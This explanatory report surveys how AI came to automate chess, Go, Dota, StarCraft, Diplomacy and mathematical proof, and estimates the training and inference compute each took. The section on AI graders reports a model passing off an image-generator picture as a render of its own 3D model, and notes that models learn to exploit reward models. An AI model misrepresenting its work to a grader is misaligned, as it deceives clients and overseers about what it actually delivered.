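# Which cognitive tasks AI automates first, and how much compute each needs

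## What automating a task means, and how its compute is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the mental work that only people used to do, such as playing games, proving theorems and writing software. It has taken on this work in an order that most people did not expect, because how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a report on tests with real freelance projects, gives examples. Current AI systems finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music or play-testing a video game, which a skilled professional does quickly. The computing power (compute) behind each task also differs by many powers of ten. Comparing such tasks requires a fixed definition of "automated" and a way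 to count compute.

### Tasks, jobs and paid work

A task is a unit of work with a start, an end and a standard for success. A job is a bundle of tasks. For example, translating a contract is one task in a company translator's job, which also includes finding out what the client meant and remembering which terms the lawyers rejected last year.

Test results mostly cover tasks rather than whole jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, and no program can score how well those dealings went. Because an experienced employee already knows the project, METR compares its eight-hour tasks with what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, which is less than the experienced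 employee could do in that time.

A task counts as automated when AI does all of it, to a standard that the person who needs the work accepts, and for no more than a human would cost. Laboratory results often meet only some of these conditions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, often compare a new model with older models instead of with people. Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research institute Epoch AI gave six models its own routine work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

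The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs, comes closer to the full definition. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the index consists of 240 real freelance projects that took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. When the index came out, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

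Cost can rule out automation even where the machine is able to do the work. The projects averaged about $580 of human work, and the Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 each. But a client also pays for failed attempts. If every attempt used its full allowance, each accepted project would cost about $950, not counting the time needed to sort the good work from the bad. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision would be worth automating.

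### Counting compute

AI models consist largely of floating-point numbers, which computers store as some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) defines a floating-point operation, or FLOP, as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. People write large totals as powers of ten, so 1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, according to the documentation of GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation.

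Training compute is the number of operations used once to produce a model, and inference compute is the number used each time the model does a task. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide shows how to work out both from the model's size, which is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of roughly three quarters of a word. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. During training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. This takes about 4 more FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text.

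DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them in specialised blocks, but it activates only 49 billion for each token, and only those count towards the compute. DeepSeek first trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

- Writing one token: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 1e11 FLOP
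- Writing a million tokens in the course of a task: 1e11 × 1 million = 1e17 FLOP
- Training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1e25 FLOP

An H100 at full speed would process the million tokens in about 100 seconds. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of a chip's peak speed. At 40%, ten thousand H100s would need four weeks to train the model. Training uses about as much compute as a hundred million tasks of a million tokens each, so the training compute per task depends almost entirely on how much people use the model.

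The sum is rough because it leaves out both later rounds of training and attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and accounts for most of the compute on very long texts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates more parameters than DeepSeek-V3.2, but after a million tokens of text it needs only 27% as many operations per token, largely because DeepSeek redesigned attention.

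Many developers keep the size of their models secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they are assumed to reach. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of chip time on V100s, an older Nvidia chip, which at 30% of peak comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the error at a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models, and about 30 for models such as GPT-4, where it had to rely on second-hand reports.

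Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, which is 2025 in GATE. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a run of 1e25 FLOP would count as 4e25 effective FLOP. Training and inference compute can also substitute for each other up to a point, since a model that reasons for longer can match one with more training. Epoch AI assumes in GATE that a hundredfold increase in inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

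FLOP do not measure everything that limits a computer. A chip sits idle when it cannot fetch its data in time, and Carlsmith notes that memory and communication are often the bottleneck. The difference shows up in the industry's growth figures. Epoch AI's *Publications* list for November 2026 includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

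### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain can do every task that people do, so its compute is a natural standard of comparison. But brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for the brain is a translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) acknowledges. Carlsmith, whose estimate for the funder Open Philanthropy is the most widely used, consulted more than 30 experts and asked the narrower question of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do anything the brain can do, given the right software.

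The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons, and the shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the arithmetic. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Modelling what determines whether each of the 1e11 neurons fires gives about the same range.

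Other methods provide a check on this one. An image classifier that recognizes images about as well as people do needs about 1e10 FLOP/s. Scaling that figure up from the small part of the visual cortex that might do comparable work gives between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Carlsmith calls some of the inputs "very made-up". Physics limits a computer running on the brain's 20 watts to at most about 7e21 standard FLOP/s, which is a loose upper bound. Estimates based on the brain's communication bandwidth range from 1e14 FLOP/s or less to 3e17.

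Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, and gave less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 1e21. Estimating how much compute an existing system uses can show how much is enough, but a different system could need far less.

Later work has not narrowed the range much, because nobody knows which biological details matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 1e16 as its central value, with a factor of ten either way, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* still relies on Carlsmith's 1e15. The models of the worm *C. elegans* described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reproduce basic movement and little else of what the worm does, even though it has about 300 neurons, biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and an ordinary computer can run the simulations.

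A factor of ten either side of 1e15 gives a range of 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so the estimated compute for growing up and learning is 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. Erdil uses the middle value, 1e24. These estimates exclude the compute of the evolution that produced the brain.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at the top of that range. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 1e26 FLOP. Developers have therefore trained single models with more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, and those models still fail at things people can do. Erdil takes this as evidence that current training algorithms are worse than the brain's in many domains. Forecasters use brain compute to predict how much compute automation will need, but training a model with more than that amount does not by itself automate a task.

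The comparison can look very different when a model is in use. An hour of human thought at 1e15 FLOP/s comes to 3.6e18 FLOP. A million tokens from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or about 750,000 words, take as much compute as 100 seconds of human thought.

| Computation | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one printed character | about 1e6 | Epoch AI |
| Classifying one image (ResNet-152) | 1e10 | Carlsmith |
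| Writing a million tokens (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 1e17 | calculated from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| One hour of a human brain | 4e17 to 4e19 | working range above |
| Training ResNet-152 | 1e19 | Carlsmith |
| Training ImageGPT | 8e21 | Epoch AI |
| A human brain to age 30 | 1e23 to 1e25 | working range above |
| Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1e25 | calculated from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Training Grok-3 | over 1e26 | Epoch AI |

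### Who or what grades the work

A language model first learns by imitation, predicting the next token of text written mostly by people. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve a problem. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt rather than a human example to copy, and the resources needed to produce that score, as well as its quality, vary enormously between tasks.

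A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check quickly and easily, usually with a program. A sudoku, for example, is slow to solve but trivial to check. A judgment task is one whose result can be assessed only by an expert or by waiting for a slow real-world outcome. AI researcher Jason Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

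Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The easiest tasks to train on have an answer that everyone agrees on and a check that takes seconds, runs on many attempts at once, tracks quality closely and can rank good answers above passable ones. People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of tests for code. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, but Wei also says that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence.

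The mechanism is still plausible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and that a model can hardly cheat when the check and the goal are the same. For judgment tasks, developers have usually trained a second model on human ratings and used its scores. The second model only approximates what people want, and the model being trained learns to exploit the differences. DeepSeek instead had its V4 models grade answers against written criteria, and reported in *DeepSeek-V4* that this worked better and required few human ratings.

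The Remote Labor Index gives a reason for caution about AI graders. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the substitution. A developer who trained a model on that judge's scores could end up rewarding this kind of deception.

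Many tasks fall into both categories. Software, for example, has to pass its tests, but other programmers also have to be able to work with it. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it graded their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring alone.

### Long tasks

A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and cannot be split into separate short tasks. Work is not long-horizon just because it takes many hours. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a long-horizon task, because each repair uncovers new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

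Work of this kind requires strategic tracking, which means keeping an accurate, current picture of goals, commitments, other actors and one's own past actions. Part of the difficulty is storage. DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to work out again where it was in the problem. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of its reasoning in tasks that involve software tools. Storage is necessary but not enough, because the model can still overlook a promise in a complete record, or the record can contain a plan that is out of date.

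Sustained agency is the pursuit of a goal for days or longer without a human restarting or correcting the work. A short negotiation requires strategic tracking but not sustained agency. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long a system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that succeeds at a task that takes an expert a full day may have run for only an hour or two.

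For both a chess program and an AI that manages a shop, we can ask when AI reached the human standard and how much compute it needed. The date depends on whether the standard is a world champion, a paid professional or a newcomer to the work. The compute consists of the amount used to train the system and the amount used each time it runs.

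## Chess, Go and Dota, where a simulator keeps the score

Machines passed the best human players at checkers in 1994 and at chess in 1997. By 2019 they had also passed them at Go and reached the top ranks of two video games where a single game takes thousands of decisions. Over those two decades, the compute moved from inference to training. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used nearly all its compute during the game, while later programs used most of theirs beforehand, playing against themselves.

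### Chess by speed

In May 1997 Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Most of that speed came from 480 custom chips, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). At three minutes a move, it could examine about 36 billion positions before each move. Its programmers wrote rules for scoring a position and tuned them with the help of grandmasters, so it had no training phase in the modern sense.

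In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) used the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A robot vision program needs about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions a second, which is at the low end of the range in the previous section. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for the estimate.

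The support is weak because nobody has measured that thirtieth independently. A given playing strength also requires much less computing power than it once did. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament against human masters in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 300 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

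FLOP are a poor measure of these machines' computation because special-purpose chess chips do little floating-point arithmetic. IBM's *Deep Blue* page lists the computer at 11.38 billion FLOP/s, nearly 300 times less than the 3 million MIPS.

Money also affected how early computers mastered chess. Moravec, better known for his evolutionary explanation of why chess is easy for machines, pointed out that most AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Chess was the main visible exception because its prestige led computer companies to lend their best machines. Chess programs therefore had far more compute than programs for reading or translation.

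### Go by self-play

Go offers many more moves at each turn than chess, so it is much harder to search by speed alone. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and pick out promising moves. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, 3–0, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). That version had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

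AlphaZero starts with the rules and a network that plays at random, and then repeats a cycle:

1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. The program tries out 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess.
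3. The program plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results.

The better network then produces better games to learn from. No one has to supply examples, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) to play 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000.

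After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Training let AlphaZero search far fewer positions, although it did far more arithmetic on each one.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 300,000 times that of AlexNet, an influential image classifier. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6e19 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5e23 FLOP. That is at the bottom of the range for a human brain's computation from birth to age 30, and the program learned only one board game. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that AlphaGo Zero and the AlphaGo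 version that beat Ke Jie were the first AI models above 1e23 FLOP. The next model at a similar scale was a Google chatbot released in 2020.

Later programs learned Go with much less compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which needed a fiftieth of the compute of comparable methods. In 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, it overtook ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero trained on thousands of chips for two weeks. If KataGo's chips were V100s running at the efficiency assumed earlier for ImageGPT, its run took less than 2e21 FLOP. The first program to succeed at a task can therefore use far more compute than the task requires.

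A program that is superhuman on average can still have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, and the opponent beat it.

### The price of strength in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which training and inference compute can replace each other in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex suits this study because enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on all of these boards, so Jones could compare the models with perfect play.

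The results are in Elo points, the rating system of competitive chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Between random and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A model with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. With perfect play at zero, the fitted line is:

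Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Setting Elo to zero gives about 1e11 FLOP for perfect play on a 3×3 board and 2e16 on a 9×9 board. The formula gives 4e24 for the 19×19 board used for Go, though that is far beyond anything Jones tested. Within the tested range, results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar findings by Neumann and Gros for the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

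Jones then varied how many positions the trained models searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, using ten times as much training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position. For example, if one Hex program took 1e16 FLOP to train and 1.5e9 FLOP per move, an equally strong program trained with 1e17 FLOP would take 1e8 FLOP per move.

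| Moves played | Less training, more search | More training, less search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2e16 FLOP | 1.0e17 FLOP |
| 64 million | 1.1e17 FLOP | 1.1e17 FLOP |
| 1 billion | 1.5e18 FLOP | 2.0e17 FLOP |

The extra training saves more compute than it uses once the system has played about 64 million moves. A researcher who needs a few thousand games would therefore use less compute overall by training less and searching more, while a company with millions of players would use less by training more and searching less. The amount of search that extra training replaces probably differs between tasks. For the same tenfold change in training, Epoch AI assumes a factor of 100 in its GATE model, rather than 15.

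Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at inference than in training, and suggested a reason why extra training compute does not replace more inference compute. Search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

### Longer games with hidden information

A typical game of chess lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, usually for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game. For each decision, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, compared with about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. It could see only the parts of the map near its own team.

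A win or loss at the end reveals little about which of the 20,000 decisions mattered, so the developers also scored events along the way, such as deaths and resources collected. A version trained to value rewards over the next 6 to 12 minutes beat one trained to look only three minutes ahead, so the method could link an action to consequences thousands of steps later.

OpenAI (2019) reported that its Dota program played about 45,000 years of games against itself over ten months. Berner and colleagues put the training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7e22 FLOP. Running the finished program took far less. It had 159 million parameters and used one copy for each of its five characters, so at 2 FLOP per parameter per step, a whole game took about 3e13 FLOP. A human brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in about a thirtieth of a second.

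OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champion team, 2–0 in April 2019. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, including 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it.

The program had help that human players do not get:

- Both sides could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and the match left out items that let a player control several units at once.
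- Hand-written rules, not the network, decided which items to buy.
- The program received the state of the game as lists of numbers and took in all of it at once, while a person has to look around the map on a screen.

The limit on characters mattered most. OpenAI tried training with up to 25, but with the new characters the program had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players by the time of the match. Its skill did not carry over quickly to a larger version of the same game.

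DeepMind trained a program to play StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands up to hundreds of units. A game takes tens of thousands of time steps, with about 1e26 possible actions at each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports 5–0 victories over two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. These games used one map and one of the three playable races, and the program could see all of its units without moving the camera. MaNa then beat a version that had to control the camera and had trained for only a week.

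*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the final AlphaStar, which had to view the game through the camera and had a cap on its rate of actions. It played all three races anonymously on the public server and ranked above 99.8% of human players, a lower standard than beating the world champion. Because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the test also did not show whether people could learn to exploit the program over repeated games.

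AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could not learn the game from self-play alone. A player who has learned to fight with ground units gets worse on first trying aircraft, and random experiments almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft effective. DeepMind therefore first trained the program to imitate recorded human games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without human data rated below the game's weakest built-in opponent. StarCraft strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so DeepMind trained a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

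DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. In the LessWrong forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) estimated from these figures that the training took 2e23 FLOP in total, assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed.

| Program | Result | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Beat the world chess champion | No comparable training |
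| Hex model, 2021 | Perfect play on a 9×9 board | 2e16 |
| KataGo, 2019 | Overtook a copy of AlphaZero at Go | Under 2e21 |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Beat the Dota 2 world champions | 7e22 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Superhuman at Go | 1.5e23 |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Top 0.2% of ranked StarCraft II players | 2e23 |

A game of Dota 2 has more than a hundred times as many decisions as a game of Go, yet training OpenAI Five took about half as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero. The comparison is rough, since the programs differ in efficiency and in how much of the full game they played, but it shows that length alone does not put a game with hidden information out of reach or make it take more compute to learn.

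### Diplomacy, where the other players matter

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented a program called Cicero and explained why self-play is not enough for this game. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods will eventually find a strategy that cannot lose on average. That guarantee disappears once players can cooperate, because programs that practise only with each other may settle on habits that people do not share. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even when the players could not talk.

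Cicero therefore relied on records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. One part of the program predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and plans Cicero's own move. During self-play training, this part was penalised for straying too far from human behaviour. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes messages that fit the plan, and filters remove any that are nonsensical or would give away too much. The program makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message.

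Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know it was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero had to track the intentions of six other players, but it kept an exact copy of the board and of every message it had exchanged. Access to the board and a plan also improved its messages. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 37% of Cicero's to be high quality, against 21% for a language model that had neither.

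### What the simulator provides

A game program can practise on a perfect copy of its task. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out exactly which position follows each move and who has won, so winning is about as verifiable as a task can be, even though playing well takes great judgment.

Adapting to even small rule changes takes a lot of compute. The publisher of Dota 2 updated the game during the project, and OpenAI was also changing its own software, so the developers adapted the partly trained network more than twenty times instead of starting over. They later trained a new program without such changes. It took 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original compute, and won over 98% of its games against the original.

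Repetition is the hardest feature of these games to reproduce elsewhere. OpenAI Five gained an average of 250 years of experience a day because thousands of copies of the game ran at once, and losing a game harmed nobody. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It partly addressed this by training a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, after which the hand turned a real one. That approach works where engineers can write down the physics. Cicero's developers needed a large archive of how people had played Diplomacy because human players were much harder to simulate than the rules. A company that wants to train a program to manage its staff would need either a faithful simulation of those people or records of many comparable attempts to manage people.

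## Mathematical proof

A program can check a mathematical proof, just as it can check who has won a game of chess. But a chess player chooses among about 35 moves, while the next line of a proof can be almost anything, including a definition nobody has used before. AI systems went from struggling with school contests in early 2024 to settling famous open problems in 2026.

### From school contests to research

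At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best school pupils write full proofs for six problems. In July 2024 DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind both announced gold-medal results, as the computer scientist Aaronson noted on his blog. Their models read the problems and wrote the proofs in English, within the contest's time limit.

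Contest problems have fairly short solutions that the organisers already know, whereas an open problem may have no short solution, and the conjecture may be false. In September 2025, Aaronson thought that OpenAI's GPT-5 could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, argued in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his papers and verifying the proof. In the blog's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

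The largest batch of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples.

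### How a model finds a proof

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. It tries an approach, runs into a contradiction and goes back. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a longer text means more computation on the same problem. In September 2024, OpenAI reported results for its model o1 on the AIME, an American contest of 15 questions with whole-number answers. GPT-4o, an older model that did not reason at length, got 12% right. o1 got 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when the most common answer out of 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. Accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute, but OpenAI's chart had no numbers on the compute axis. The next model, o3, scored 96.7% that December.

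Models learn to reason this way through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where a program scores each attempt only by its final answer. This method gives full marks to a bad argument that ends in a lucky guess, and it can't score the many research problems that have no final number to compare.

Proof checkers solve this by examining every step. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, the author can write the numbers as 2x and 2y and their sum as 2(x + y). Lean accepts this step because it follows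 from the rules of arithmetic. If the author wrote the sum as 2xy instead, Lean would reject the proof.

Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one mathematicians intended, so a person still has to read the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Models now also write the formal proof, which used to be the slow part. Fortnow notes that several well-known formalisation projects needed teams of volunteers.

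A reliable checker also makes it worthwhile to run many attempts at once. If a single attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one, and 460 give a 99% chance. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct proof among hundreds of plausible failures.

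### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. A grid with smaller spacing can do better. A circle with a radius of 5 grid steps around a grid point passes through 12 other grid points, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If 5 grid steps equal one unit, every point far enough from the edge has 12 partners. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, but the number of partners per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1.

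An internal model at OpenAI (2026) disproved this conjecture in May. For infinitely many values of n, it showed how to place the points so that the number of pairs is at least n to the power 1 + δ, where δ is a fixed positive number. Any such δ, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point grows only fivefold when the number of points grows by a factor of 1e50.

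The grid construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. A sum of two squares a² + b² factorises as (a + bi)(a − bi), so a number with many suitable factors can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. It then used theorems from algebraic number theory to show that such systems exist. Specialists knew these theorems but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in the plane.

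OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and gave them to a general-purpose model, which produced the proof without a search system built for this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that explains it and puts it in context. One of them, Thomas Bloom, gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt calling the proof the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

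### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to another point by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, so no two neighbouring points land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that breaks the rule. Its three coordinates are:

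- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check both facts by hand.

Finding the map was far harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao counts 1,299 coefficients of the determinant that must all cancel. A polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, which gives 360 across the three coordinates, so brute force would be very unlikely to find the map.

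Tao explains the example through polynomial multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three starting pairs lead to the same cubic. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, it is still possible to tell which root came from which polynomial after a small change to the pair, so the multiplication is reversible near that pair. The remaining step is to cut out a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of slice works, but Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

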